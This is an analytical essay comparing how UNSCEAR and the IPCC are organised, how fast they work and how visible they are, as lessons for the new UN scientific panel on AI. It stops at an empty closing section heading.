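# Low public profile and slow reporting as a source of lasting scientific authority: UNSCEAR, the IPCC and assessments of AI

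## What are UNSCEAR and the IPCC, and what gives a scientific body authority?

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is a committee of scientists from 31 states. It evaluates how much ionizing radiation (radiation energetic enough to strip electrons from atoms) people and other living things receive, and how it affects them. The UN General Assembly created it in 1955. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988 and does comparable work on the climate for 195 member governments. Both bodies mainly review research by others, write for decision-makers, and have no power to give orders. The IPCC is famous and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, while UNSCEAR gets little press attention. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence, and observers began looking for existing bodies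 it could learn from. This gave practical importance to the question of whether UNSCEAR's low profile has helped it, and what disadvantages it has brought.

### UNSCEAR

UNSCEAR was created in response to nuclear weapons tests. By 1955, people in many countries feared fallout, the radioactive debris that tests scatter through the atmosphere, and the death of a Japanese seaman after an American test had increased that fear. At least one government that wanted an inquiry expected it to be slow. In that year's debate at the UN General Assembly, Australia's representative said there was apparently no cause for alarm so far, but that it was hardly justifiable to leave the matter there. The representative thought a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects of artificial radiation, but that meanwhile the UN could organise research and measurement to give later generations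 a basis for comparison.

The UN General Assembly set up the committee through resolution 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), which it adopted without a vote on 3 December. India and the Soviet Union had wanted seats for several neutral and communist states, including mainland China, and a compromise with the United States gave seats to Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. The Assembly has enlarged the committee four times since. The names and totals below come from UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024). Slovakia, Russia and Germany later took over the seats of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

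| Year | States that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | 15 |
| 1973 | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

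The United States and the Soviet Union were both on the list at the height of the Cold War. Today it includes both India and Pakistan, and both Russia and Ukraine, though membership shows only that a state wanted a seat.

In 1973 the Assembly also widened the subject from fallout to the risks of ionizing radiation from all sources, including radon gas from rock, medical scans, radiotherapy, nuclear power and burning coal. UNSCEAR still sets no radiation standards, makes no recommendations about nuclear testing, and does not weigh a technology's risks against its economic benefits. For example, one of its recent evaluations concerns second cancers, which some patients develop years after radiotherapy because part of the dose landed outside the tumour. UNSCEAR's experts examine how large that risk is and what affects it, but they do not decide how much of it a hospital or regulator should accept.

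A group of international agencies is the first to use the committee's findings. They draw on them when writing safety standards, such as the Basic Safety Standards issued under the auspices of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and these standards then inform laws and regulations.

UNSCEAR reports directly to the General Assembly. Its secretariat, in Vienna, belongs administratively to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which has hosted it since 1976. The head of the secretariat therefore reports to the committee on matters of substance and to a UNEP deputy director on administration, as the UN's internal auditors describe in OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026). In June 2025 the committee complained to the Assembly that UNEP seemed to be moving from supporting it towards steering it, as though the committee existed to serve UNEP's programme.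 The auditors found that the only memorandum specific to the arrangement, from 1977, was largely out of date and did not make clear who was responsible for what. After fifty years, UNSCEAR's independence from UNEP still depends to a surprising degree on custom.

### The IPCC

The IPCC began with a broader remit than UNSCEAR. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set it up in 1988, and the General Assembly asked it to review the science of climate change and its social and economic effects, recommend possible responses, and suggest elements for a future climate treaty. This remit soon narrowed, as Hughes describes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. After the panel published its first report in 1990, the Assembly gave the job of formulating policy to a separate negotiating committee, whose work led to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992.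 The IPCC continued to give the negotiators scientific and technical advice, a division of labour roughly like the one UNSCEAR had from the start.

The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and mitigation, meaning ways to limit the change. Work on mitigation involves energy, transport and land use, which brings the IPCC much closer to national economic policy than UNSCEAR. The panel may describe policy options, but governments decide which to adopt.

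Those governments also control the IPCC. Strictly speaking, the panel consists of its 195 member governments, which decide which reports to commission, elect the scientists who lead the work, and agree on each sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials read. UNSCEAR's members are also scientists who represent states. Neither body is outside government, but they differ in how many governments take part and how closely those governments are involved in the wording.

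### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Both bodies produce scientific assessments, which Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define as formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form that should help people decide. They include the word "public" to exclude technical advice for a minister's private use. The definition also distinguishes a low profile from secrecy. Anyone can read UNSCEAR's studies on its website, but few people do.

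Most users of an assessment cannot check it. A health ministry that adopts a dose limit will not reanalyse the cancer statistics of the atomic-bomb survivors, so it relies on people who have. A scientific body has authority when others use its findings without redoing its work. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) uses a simple story to examine how a body gains this authority. It is the working paper behind a much shorter journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

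Cash and colleagues distinguish between the salience, credibility and legitimacy of scientific advice. Advice is salient if it bears on a choice that an official faces and arrives while the choice is still open. A scientist may know a great deal and still answer questions that the official never asked. Advice is credible if it appears to meet the standards of sound science, which matters when scientists disagree and the official must decide whom to believe. Legitimacy becomes a concern when the advice must also serve officials from other countries with other interests. The process behind the advice is legitimate if those affected accept how the questions and experts were chosen and believe that their country's concerns were heard.

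On this account, an assessment needs enough credibility, salience and legitimacy, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific survey from the 1990s, lacked salience. Its main audience was the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen to answer. The early IPCC was salient because governments were about to negotiate a climate treaty, and its organisers protected its credibility through peer review and strict vetting of participants. But it lacked legitimacy for participants from developing countries, who began to ask why the work included so few of their scientists and so little of their point of view.

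Clark and colleagues treat the three qualities as judgements that users make, so the same document can have authority in one office and none in the next. People who lack the expertise to judge the science look instead at who took part, whether the procedure seemed to favour interests over evidence, and whether the organisation has been right before. A body that has existed for decades has an advantage on the last of these because it has a record to point to. Cash and colleagues also note that people more readily find information credible, salient or legitimate when others already do, which helps organisations that are well known, at least among those whose opinion counts.

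The qualities also conflict. Involving officials helps scientists ask the questions that officials need answered, but it makes the work look more political and lets critics allege interference. UNSCEAR mostly keeps officials at a distance, while the IPCC involves them more closely.

Researchers still use the scheme; *From regional climate models to usable information*, for instance, applies it to local climate projections. It has limits as evidence. Clark and colleagues drew it from case studies, mostly of environmental problems, and offered it as a set of propositions for others to test. They regard the three qualities as necessary for influence but not sufficient. In two of their own cases, on climate change and on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe, the researchers attributed the growing influence of assessments mainly to changes in politics and much less to anything the assessors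 did. The same caution applies to UNSCEAR, which may have lasted seventy years because of how it works, or because nobody with power ever had a strong reason to close it.

### Four claims about quiet and slow science

The case for a quiet and unhurried scientific body, and the case against one, come down to four claims:

1. Low publicity makes a body last.
2. Low publicity helps scientists from rival states to work together.
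3. Low publicity costs a body influence.
4. Slow work costs timeliness, so that findings are old, or late, when people need them.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

A low profile could plausibly help a scientific committee last, because politicians who never hear of it have no reason to attack it. But they also have no reason to defend it when money is short, so obscurity could just as well shorten its life. The way to find out is to look at who helped UNSCEAR when it was in trouble. The answer also depends on what "last" means, because a committee can go on meeting long after people have stopped using its findings.

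One argument is that a low profile helps rivals cooperate, because delegates concede a point more easily when nobody at home is watching. The IPCC's history gives this some support. Hughes observes that the politics around every part of the panel's work has grown along with governments' interest in it, and that accounts of the bargaining over its summaries now reach the media. But governments' interest is not the same as press attention. The IPCC's work also has wider stakes, since a finding about emissions affects every economy, unlike an UNSCEAR finding about second cancers.

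A scientific body's influence depends on who uses its work. If a few hundred specialists write the world's radiation standards and all of them know UNSCEAR, it loses little by being unknown to everyone else. But obscurity could severely limit a body's influence where action depends on voters or heads of government.

Taking five years to produce a review does little harm if the science moves slowly, but if it moves fast, the review may be useless by the time it appears. In Cash and colleagues' terms, late information loses salience, however credible it is.

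Versions of these claims appear in current advice to the UN. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a December 2025 policy brief from the United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues credit UNSCEAR with long-term stability and institutional legitimacy, but say it can be slow to evolve or to respond to emerging issues. They argue, almost in the words of the fourth claim, that AI needs faster reporting than the traditional panels offer because its capabilities can change fundamentally within months. Their support for the first two claims is weaker than it looks. They agree that UNSCEAR has lasted and has kept the trust of states through periods of tension, but they attribute this to its direct founding by the General Assembly, its money from the UN's regular budget, and above all the fact that it assesses risks and leaves regulation to others.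 They don't list low publicity as a reason, and a highly public committee could have all of these advantages.

The brief is also partly an insider's view. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN Office of Digital and Emerging Technologies, and she and her co-authors approve of the UN's decision to give AI an independent panel. Their comparison of the two older bodies is inexact. They credit UNSCEAR with 31 experts and the IPCC with 14, which would make UNSCEAR the larger body, but the 31 are member states. Hughes counts 40 elected experts in the IPCC's leadership alone, plus hundreds of authors. They also judged UNSCEAR stable just before a bad year. OIOS reports that half of the secretariat's eight posts were vacant by March 2026, and UNSCEAR had to postpone the annual session planned for that May.

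UNSCEAR is small, slow and little known, so we cannot tell from its history alone which of these features gave it authority, or whether any of them did. The Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection, which several UN agencies run together, has 15 to 20 experts and, according to Velasco and colleagues, convenes them rapidly when a new threat such as ocean plastic appears. The IPCC is large and famous, yet its full assessments come only every five to eight years. Size, pace and publicity can therefore vary independently, and someone designing a new panel could choose one of UNSCEAR's features without the other two.

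## How small, slow and quiet is UNSCEAR compared with the IPCC?

UNSCEAR is small by any count, but less clearly slow. One of its evaluations takes about as many years as a whole round of IPCC reports, although it covers a much narrower subject. UNSCEAR also publicises its work more than a reputation for obscurity would suggest. Much of the difference between the two bodies comes from how they produce a report. UNSCEAR's study of second cancers after radiotherapy, which took from 2019 to 2025, illustrates its process from the choice of subject to the printed volume.

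### How UNSCEAR evaluates a subject

UNSCEAR plans its work in five-year programmes. Since 2018, a working group of its own scientists has followed new research between the yearly sessions and reported on subjects that might deserve a full evaluation. For the 2025–2029 programme, the group examined radiation's effects on wildlife and ecosystems, on children exposed before birth, and on ageing. The committee decided that the wildlife study was urgent and asked the group how far a broader overview, already planned, could cover prenatal exposure and ageing.

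Before work can begin on a topic in the programme, the committee must endorse a project plan, and the secretariat needs enough staff and money to run the project. In 2020, for example, the committee agreed that it would evaluate the effects of radiation on the nervous system when it had the resources. According to the UN Information Service (2023), that evaluation started in April 2023.

The committee endorsed the plan for the radiotherapy study at its 66th session, in 2019. Nine members of the expert group later described the work in a set of slides, *Seconds cancers Primaires après Radiothérapie* (Lebaron-Jacobs, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experts had to estimate the risk of a second cancer from published studies and separate the effect of radiation from that of chemotherapy. They also had to set out a rigorous way to calculate the dose each organ had received, and say what data future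 researchers would need.

By UNSCEAR's count, the group had 37 experts from 17 states and four observers from international organisations, though the slides give slightly different numbers. Wesley Bolch, an American, led the group, and four of the experts served as critical reviewers. UNSCEAR can also invite scientists from states outside the committee, and for recent evaluations has recruited some from Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland. But the experts are often also national delegates. The nine people who wrote the slides all appear in UNSCEAR's lists of delegates for 2019 to 2024, so at least some of those who write an evaluation belong to the delegations that approve it. The critical reviewers only partly remedy this, because UNSCEAR counts them as members of the expert group, whereas a journal's referees have no part in the work they judge.

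The experts searched PubMed, a large database of medical research, and repeated the search as far as they could in two other databases. They found 3,095 articles and kept 1,445, which they divided among oncology, radiobiology, epidemiology and dosimetry (the measurement of radiation dose).

Only a fraction of this literature was suitable for the meta-analysis, which statistically pooled results from separate studies. The experts used studies of cancer survivors that gave the risk of a second cancer per unit of dose to the organ in which it arose. They left out studies that reported only how much a course of treatment raised the risk, because those do not show how the risk grows with dose.

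They pooled the excess relative risk per unit dose. In the simplest model, an organ that has received a dose D develops cancer at its ordinary rate multiplied by (1 + βD), where β is the excess relative risk per unit dose. If β were 0.5 per gray (the unit of absorbed dose), an organ that received 2 grays would have twice its ordinary cancer rate.

D is hard to determine for a patient treated decades ago. Hospitals do not routinely calculate the dose to the whole body, partly because they have no whole-body scan to work from. Treatment-planning software is accurate near the tumour but, as Lebaron-Jacobs and colleagues explain, much less accurate farther away, and a second cancer may arise in an organ that the treatment did not target.

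The experts pooled results for seven groups of cancers. For five of them (blood and lymph, breast, lung, digestive organs and brain), the risk per unit dose was generally much lower in radiotherapy patients than in people exposed in other ways, such as atomic bomb survivors. For sarcomas, which are cancers of connective tissue, the two kinds of study agreed within statistical error. For thyroid cancer, the result depended on the comparison study. The committee concluded that 5 to 15 per cent of cancer survivors may develop a second cancer and that radiotherapy probably causes only a small proportion of these.

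Delegations see a draft before the yearly session, and most of the argument takes place in writing. In *Results of the 71st Session*, Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues (2024), seven scientists in Russia's delegation, report that the radiotherapy draft drew 1,083 comments from 18 countries, the four reviewers and five observers. Nearly half were editorial, 366 concerned the substance, and none counted as critical. The expert group dealt with 1,040 before the session opened, leaving 43 for the meeting.

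That meeting took place in Vienna from 20 to 24 May 2024, and the delegates had four other scientific documents to consider in those five days. On the radiotherapy study, they discussed whether risk rises in a straight line with dose, as the simple model assumes. It does for many organs but not for the thyroid or for leukaemia, and the committee asked the experts to say more about this. It also wanted a short description of treatment with protons and heavy particles, which hospitals increasingly use, and the experts asked everyone present to send them papers on it. The delegates talked about how to explain a small excess risk to the public. The committee then approved the study, subject to the agreed changes.

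The findings came out in stages. On the last day of the session, the UN Information Service (2024) issued a press release in which the new chair, Sarah Baatout of Belgium, described the risk of a second cancer due to radiotherapy as very low and urged patients not to hesitate over treatment. UNSCEAR's report to the General Assembly, with about a page of conclusions, followed six weeks later. The full study, published as a scientific annex, did not appear until June 2025, though Akleyev and colleagues had expected it by early that year. For about a year, hardly anyone outside the committee could check the reasoning behind its published conclusion. The bound volume, which includes UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025), is dated December 2025.

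The committee wrote in its conclusions that fear of a second cancer should not by itself put patients off radiotherapy. Few doctors would disagree, but this is close to medical advice, which UNSCEAR normally leaves to others.

### How the IPCC writes a report

An IPCC assessment cycle begins when governments elect its scientific leaders, including two co-chairs for each working group, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments elected the sixth cycle's leaders in October 2015.

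Governments then help decide what each report will cover, a stage known as scoping, and approve its outline. In September 2017 they agreed on the outline of the sixth cycle's first main report, on the physical science of climate change. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leaders can then nominate authors, but Hughes found that most authors put themselves forward through the official who handles IPCC business in their country. Some governments choose among these volunteers, and others submit every name. The working group's leaders then choose from the CVs, considering region and gender as well as expertise.

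Two convening lead authors run each chapter, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, and review editors check that the team deals properly with comments. The IPCC pays none of them. The authors hold four main meetings and circulate a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Governments also comment on a late version of the Summary for Policymakers. The physical-science report of the sixth cycle drew about 78,000 comments over these rounds.

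In the last stage, government delegates approve the summary line by line, with the scientists present. They decide by consensus, so they must change or delete passages to accommodate any strong objection a government raises. Environmental and industry groups could once intervene too, but the IPCC restricted this in 1995, when contacts between an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations seemed to be slowing the meeting down.

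Governments accept the long report as a whole and negotiate mainly over the summary's few dozen pages. UNSCEAR's delegates also discuss in detail the findings that will go to the General Assembly, but they comment in writing on the study itself. This is practical for a study of 226 pages but would hardly be practical for one of 2,400.

Governments also control the rules for this process, which are in an appendix to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. When the panel revised the appendix in 2011, it opened the task group to every member, according to IPCC (2011). The group held four teleconferences in two months and began, as is usual at the IPCC, with a "zero-order draft" of the new procedures.

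Governments approved the physical-science summary in August 2021, and the IPCC published it with the full report three days later. The reports on impacts and on mitigation followed in February and April 2022. A synthesis of the whole cycle came out in March 2023, nearly seven and a half years after the election that began the cycle. The seventh cycle began with another election in July 2023. Governments agreed on the outlines of its three main reports in early 2025, but spent much of 2024 and 2025 disagreeing about when the reports should be ready.

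### Size

The table compares the two bodies. Most of UNSCEAR's figures come from its 2024 report to the General Assembly, and those for the IPCC's staff and cycles come from Hughes. The IPCC's author and page counts are for its 2021 physical-science report.

| | UNSCEAR | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 31 | 195 |
| Central staff | 8 posts, half of them vacant in March 2026 | 15 in the secretariat, plus 5 to 10 in each working group's support unit |
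| Main sources of money | UN regular budget, with extra contributions from six states in 2024 | A trust fund, with host governments paying for the support units |
| Experts per report | 20 to 57 | 234 |
| Years per evaluation or cycle | 5 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Length | 226 pages (radiotherapy study) | About 2,400 pages |
| Languages | 16 for the public booklet | 6 for the Summary for Policymakers |

The IPCC has some 30 to 45 people in its secretariat and support units, while UNSCEAR has eight posts. The IPCC's secretariat alone is only about twice as large as UNSCEAR's, but it organises meetings, manages money and handles communication, and has no direct part in producing the assessments. The support units do that, whereas UNSCEAR's secretariat has to cover both kinds of work.

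The budgets are harder to compare. UNSCEAR's 2024 report gives no total, and a total would understate the cost anyway, because 16 member states paid for their own delegates' travel to that year's session. The IPCC's accounts understate its cost by more, because its authors work without pay and host governments pay directly for its support units.

UNSCEAR looks less small if one counts its scientists rather than its staff. The UN Information Service put attendance at the 2024 session at around 180, although Akleyev and colleagues counted 132 experts from member states. ENULA's *La ARN participó de la 72° Sesión Anual del UNSCEAR* (2025) gives 180 for the 2025 session. Participation varies by state. Between 2019 and 2024, South Korea sent 28 different people to the sessions, China sent 24 and Ukraine sent one.

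Page counts are perhaps the best guide to scale. The radiotherapy study has 226 pages in paperback (UNSCEAR, 2026). The IPCC's physical-science report has 2,400 pages, with twelve chapters and a regional atlas, so a whole UNSCEAR evaluation is about the size of one IPCC chapter. However, 37 people work on the evaluation, compared with an average of about 18 on an IPCC chapter.

### Pace

UNSCEAR had four studies of health effects under way or just finished in 2024. The radiotherapy study took five years from decision to approval. The committee expected to need six years for a review of radiation and cancer in general, five for diseases of the heart and circulation, and seven for the nervous system, including the years before that study had staff. An IPCC cycle takes about as long, at five to eight years.

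The two bodies' timescales look similar partly because of where one starts counting. An IPCC cycle includes the election and the scoping, and it produces at least three very long reports and a synthesis. It is fairer to compare the time from the approval of a plan to the approval of the text. The IPCC's physical-science report took just under four years on that measure, and UNSCEAR's radiotherapy study, a tenth of the length, took five years. UNSCEAR then took another 13 months to publish its study, while the IPCC published its report in three days.

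The IPCC can also work faster on a single question. In December 2015 the Paris climate conference asked it for a special report on global warming of 1.5°C, and the report was ready in October 2018, less than three years later. This is probably the closest IPCC equivalent to an UNSCEAR evaluation, because it covered one subject at the request of an outside body.

The two bodies differ more in how long they take to return to a subject. The IPCC reassesses all of climate science in every cycle, whereas UNSCEAR takes up subjects one at a time. Its new review of radiation and cancer updates one from its 2006 report, and the committee planned to approve the update 19 years later. For someone who relies on these findings, the gap between reviews may matter more than the years spent writing one. Even a new study can rest on evidence several years old. The newest papers in the radiotherapy meta-analysis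 date from 2020, five years before the annex came out.

UNSCEAR keeps working between big reviews. Baatout told a committee of the UN General Assembly in 2024 that UNSCEAR had published 113 scientific annexes and five shorter white papers in 68 years, a figure that EnPress Publisher (2024) repeats from the UN's own coverage. That is about five annexes every three years. UNSCEAR also meets and reports to the Assembly every year, and the Assembly responds with a resolution, as it did on 5 December 2025. The yearly report includes the main findings of each study that UNSCEAR has just approved.

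### Publicity

UNSCEAR does seek attention. The UN Information Service issued press releases on its 2021, 2023 and 2024 sessions. In the 2024 release, Baatout calls the radiotherapy study groundbreaking, and the release describes as historic a memorandum of understanding with the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends how to limit exposure. National agencies also spread the news. In *Australia contributes to key UN radiation exposure reports* (2024), Australia's radiation agency, ARPANSA, announced the two studies approved that year and noted that one of its staff had been a lead writer.

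UNEP publishes a booklet for the general reader, *Radiation: Effects and Sources*, based on UNSCEAR's findings. It explains what radiation is, where it comes from and what it does to people and the environment. An Italian translation in 2024 brought the number of languages to 16, ten more than the UN's official six, and Bulgarian and Urdu were to follow. The text had last been updated in 2016, and UNSCEAR urged its secretariat to update it again for the committee's seventieth anniversary in 2025.

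At the 2024 session UNSCEAR also adopted a public information and outreach strategy for 2025 to 2029. UN General Assembly records from 2019 mention an earlier strategy for 2020 to 2024. The new one names the media and the general public among its audiences, along with scientists, decision-makers, students and young professionals. But its three main elements concern UNSCEAR's contribution to policy inside and outside the UN, its contacts with scientific, diplomatic, academic and professional communities, and the recruitment of young professionals to its work. None is specifically about journalists, so the strategy will probably do more to make UNSCEAR known among specialists and officials than among newspaper readers.

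UNSCEAR meets in private, and registration for its 2025 session was by invitation only (UNSCEAR, 2025). Ten international organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, took part in the 2024 session, but no environmental groups or companies did. The IPCC admits non-governmental organisations as observers and lets them nominate authors and comment on drafts, which gives many more people outside government a reason to follow its work and talk about it.

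UNSCEAR gets less press coverage than the IPCC, but the difference is harder to measure. Press releases are a poor measure because they show only what an organisation sends out. Counting news stories would be better, but the result would depend largely on the years chosen. The IPCC's coverage is concentrated around its big reports, so a count for 2021 would probably give a very different ratio from one for 2019. UNSCEAR is probably mentioned most often after nuclear accidents, when reporters want to know how dangerous the radiation is, so a count from the years after the 2011 Fukushima disaster would make it look better known than it was in 2024. A count of stories naming UNSCEAR would also miss those that use its findings but credit a national regulator.

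## Did UNSCEAR choose a low profile, and why might one protect it?

UNSCEAR's members chose to work in private, but neither they nor their governments seem to have planned for the committee to become obscure. It was in the news in the 1950s because fallout was. Some governments tried to keep the inquiry quiet for the same reason, and the scientists had their own reasons for excluding the public.

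### Why governments wanted an inquiry

In March 1954, Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, spread fallout over a much larger area than its planners had expected. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), declared the fallout far too weak to harm anyone. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) treats his statement as part of a long campaign of reassurance. AEC officials thought that public fear of nuclear weapons could undermine national security. They kept some findings about radiation secret and publicly questioned others to suggest that more data were needed, no matter how strong the existing data were. Scientists, including some who had worked closely with the AEC, began to contradict them.

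India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in April 1954 for a standstill on nuclear tests. The nuclear powers found it easy to support an inquiry, which required much less of them. When a British MP asked in 1955 whether the government would back India's proposal for an international commission on radiation, the minister replied that Britain had already co-sponsored a resolution to create a scientific committee (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 November 1955 vol 546 cc167-8W*, 1955). The General Assembly's political committee had adopted the resolution unanimously on 7 November.

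Opponents of testing hoped that an inquiry would produce evidence for a ban. Historians have found that the states that tested had less obvious motives. A study by respected scientists could restore public trust. It could also delay a ban, because governments could say they were waiting for the results. Military services also had an interest in any network that collected radioactive debris, which can reveal what kind of bomb a rival has exploded. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, traces the monitoring of fallout back to military surveillance in the late 1940s and describes the diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques that served to control the new committee's scientific debate and public image.

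Delay is the most serious of these charges, and the evidence for it is mixed. Australia's representative spoke of waiting a hundred years for an answer on genetic effects, but the resolution gave the committee only until July 1958, about two and a half years, to produce a full report. The UN General Assembly's published record of the 1955 debate shows that one delegate thanked the sponsors for deleting the words "if appropriate" from the passage on yearly reports. Governments that only wanted to bury the subject could have left those words in. The same delegate complained that the draft would stop the committee from considering information from outside the UN's member states, which would have excluded mainland China because it had no seat at the UN.

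The plainest evidence that a government wanted little publicity is an American memorandum of 14 March 1956, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b* (1956). A staff member of the board, which coordinated the execution of US national security policy, had asked other departments what publicity problems the committee's first session might cause. The departments expected "unfriendly sources" to raise China's exclusion and the dangers of further tests. The United States was then preparing a new series in the Pacific. Its mission at the UN was therefore playing the meeting "in low key", without press releases or statements, and the US Information Agency had drafted guidance on how to treat the story.

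However, the memorandum concerns a single session, which officials expected to deal only with organisation. The UN also departed from the American line by sending a film crew. Its footage, *Scientific Committee on Effects of Atomic Radiation 1st Meeting* (1956), includes a statement by the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, and close-ups of scientists from ten countries. The footage has sound for Hammarskjöld's statement but not for the scientists at their table.

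### What the scientists chose

Ray Appleyard, a British biologist, became UNSCEAR's secretary in 1956. He loved the UN and saw it as a "beacon of hope", according to a biography by EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, so he was not a detached observer, but he saw the committee's work firsthand. In 1959 he described its methods in an article for the bulletin of the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

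Appleyard wrote that the members had deliberately made their methods as flexible and informal as they could. They held few plenary meetings with official records, and used these to hold elections, set dates and adopt texts they had already agreed. They did the real work in closed working groups, which kept no official record and did not always give the other members even a summary. A group's membership could change from day to day, depending on who knew most about the problem. Appleyard thought a technical group needed a hard problem, a good chairman, a blackboard and plenty of chalk.

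Appleyard believed that privacy kept frank scientific talk from taking on political significance. As a result, he said, the committee divided more between biologists and physicists than between countries. This is hard to check because the groups kept no records. By contrast, Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes a technical conference of the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and data handling. Appleyard also mentions that diplomats from the national missions were always available to advise UNSCEAR's scientists on how to keep a discussion scientific. He considered this help, but it could also be seen as supervision.

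A reputation for detachment is weak evidence that a body was actually detached. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of radiation that many people took to be independent of government, but the Academy's scientists had carefully negotiated it with the AEC and Britain's Medical Research Council. Governments may have tried to steer UNSCEAR while its members worked on the science, mostly sincerely.

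Two other early decisions affected the committee's profile. It refused to set maximum permissible doses because its members regarded these as political decisions for governments. And although it met in private, it published its arguments in long annexes with full references and agreed to print any minority view in full, so that outside experts could follow the reasoning and reject it if they wished. Nothing in Appleyard's article suggests that he wanted UNSCEAR to have fewer readers. He thought it had taken courage to publish estimates of the harm from fallout, which no official body had done before. He complained that people made too much of the numbers and overlooked the importance of the attempt.

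### How UNSCEAR became obscure

At a reception in Vienna for UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary, Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA, called UNSCEAR "one of the least understood acronyms in the world" (Blix 2006, *Address at the reception to mark the 50th Anniversary*). He had told a friend that it had to do with atomic radiation. "Good acronym," the friend replied, "radiation is kind of SCARY." Blix meant the joke as a criticism, although it is sometimes useful to people who think the committee prospered by staying out of sight. Later in the speech he urged UNSCEAR to make itself better known and said that its scientists had a duty to take part in public debate, though he understood why they were reluctant.

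Their reluctance and the closed meetings are evidence that UNSCEAR's low profile was partly chosen. But the committee has worked in private since 1956, and it still attracted attention in its first few years. When its first full report came out in 1958, the UN General Assembly gave it a general debate in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. Today the Assembly sends UNSCEAR's reports to its Fourth Committee, which also handles outer space and decolonisation. Private meetings may help to keep a body obscure, but they cannot by themselves explain why people lost interest in UNSCEAR.

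The narrow mandate also dates from the start, so it has the same weakness as an explanation. It probably explains why the press follows other radiation bodies more closely. A committee that makes no recommendations gives reporters little to write about, and agencies with more power get more attention. Lindee and colleagues put the IAEA at the centre of their history for this reason. In 2022 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, led inspectors into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied. UNSCEAR, which estimates radiation risk, has no comparable role.

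UNSCEAR's subject became less newsworthy after 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Its work moved gradually towards medicine, natural radiation and nuclear power, which expose many people to radiation but seldom make the news. Chernobyl and Fukushima revived interest for a time, which also points to the subject as the main cause of the low profile. Another possible explanation is the secretariat's move from New York to Vienna, a long way from the journalists and ambassadors at UN headquarters. A 1998 UN General Assembly document records that in New York the office of the Under-Secretary-General for Special Political Affairs had handled the secretariat's administration. The dull subject matter probably had more effect than the move, but the two overlapped in time.

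Lack of money has helped to keep UNSCEAR obscure. *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (Physics Today, 2002) reports that it had $674,000 for 2002 and 2003 together, roughly half its budget of a decade earlier. It could not afford its annual meeting, so it would not have hired a press officer. But this evidence comes from long after the 1950s, and UNSCEAR's obscurity may instead have led to the lack of money, because a little-known body is easy to cut.

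### How the IPCC became famous

The IPCC also began with governments that wanted more control. Shardul Agrawala's *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (1998) traces its form largely to a disagreement inside the US government. In 1985 a conference of scientists in Villach, Austria, had warned of serious warming and urged governments to consider a treaty. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, was pressing for one, but American departments disagreed about whether the science justified it. They could all accept an assessment by experts whom governments would choose. It might build the case for a treaty, but it also delayed a decision and took the subject away from a small group of scientists who answered to nobody. Some historians see UNSCEAR's origins similarly.

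If governments had hoped the IPCC would keep climate science manageable, they were soon disappointed. Its first report fed directly into treaty negotiations. The second, in 1995, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and the panel made determined enemies. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the panel's scientists in the *Wall Street Journal* of altering a chapter after governments had accepted it. The scientists answered that the panel's rules had required them to revise it. By the time the IPCC won the Nobel Peace Prize, newspapers planned ahead for its reports.

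The IPCC's high profile owed something to publicity work, but more to the stakes. Coal and oil companies stood to lose from a climate treaty and environmental groups wanted a strict one, so both had reason to keep talking about the panel. UNSCEAR attracted attention for similar reasons while a nuclear test ban was undecided, and lost it once the ban was signed. The designers of a scientific body can decide how many members it has and how often it reports, but they have much less control over whether the public cares about its subject.

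### Fewer attacks, and fewer defenders

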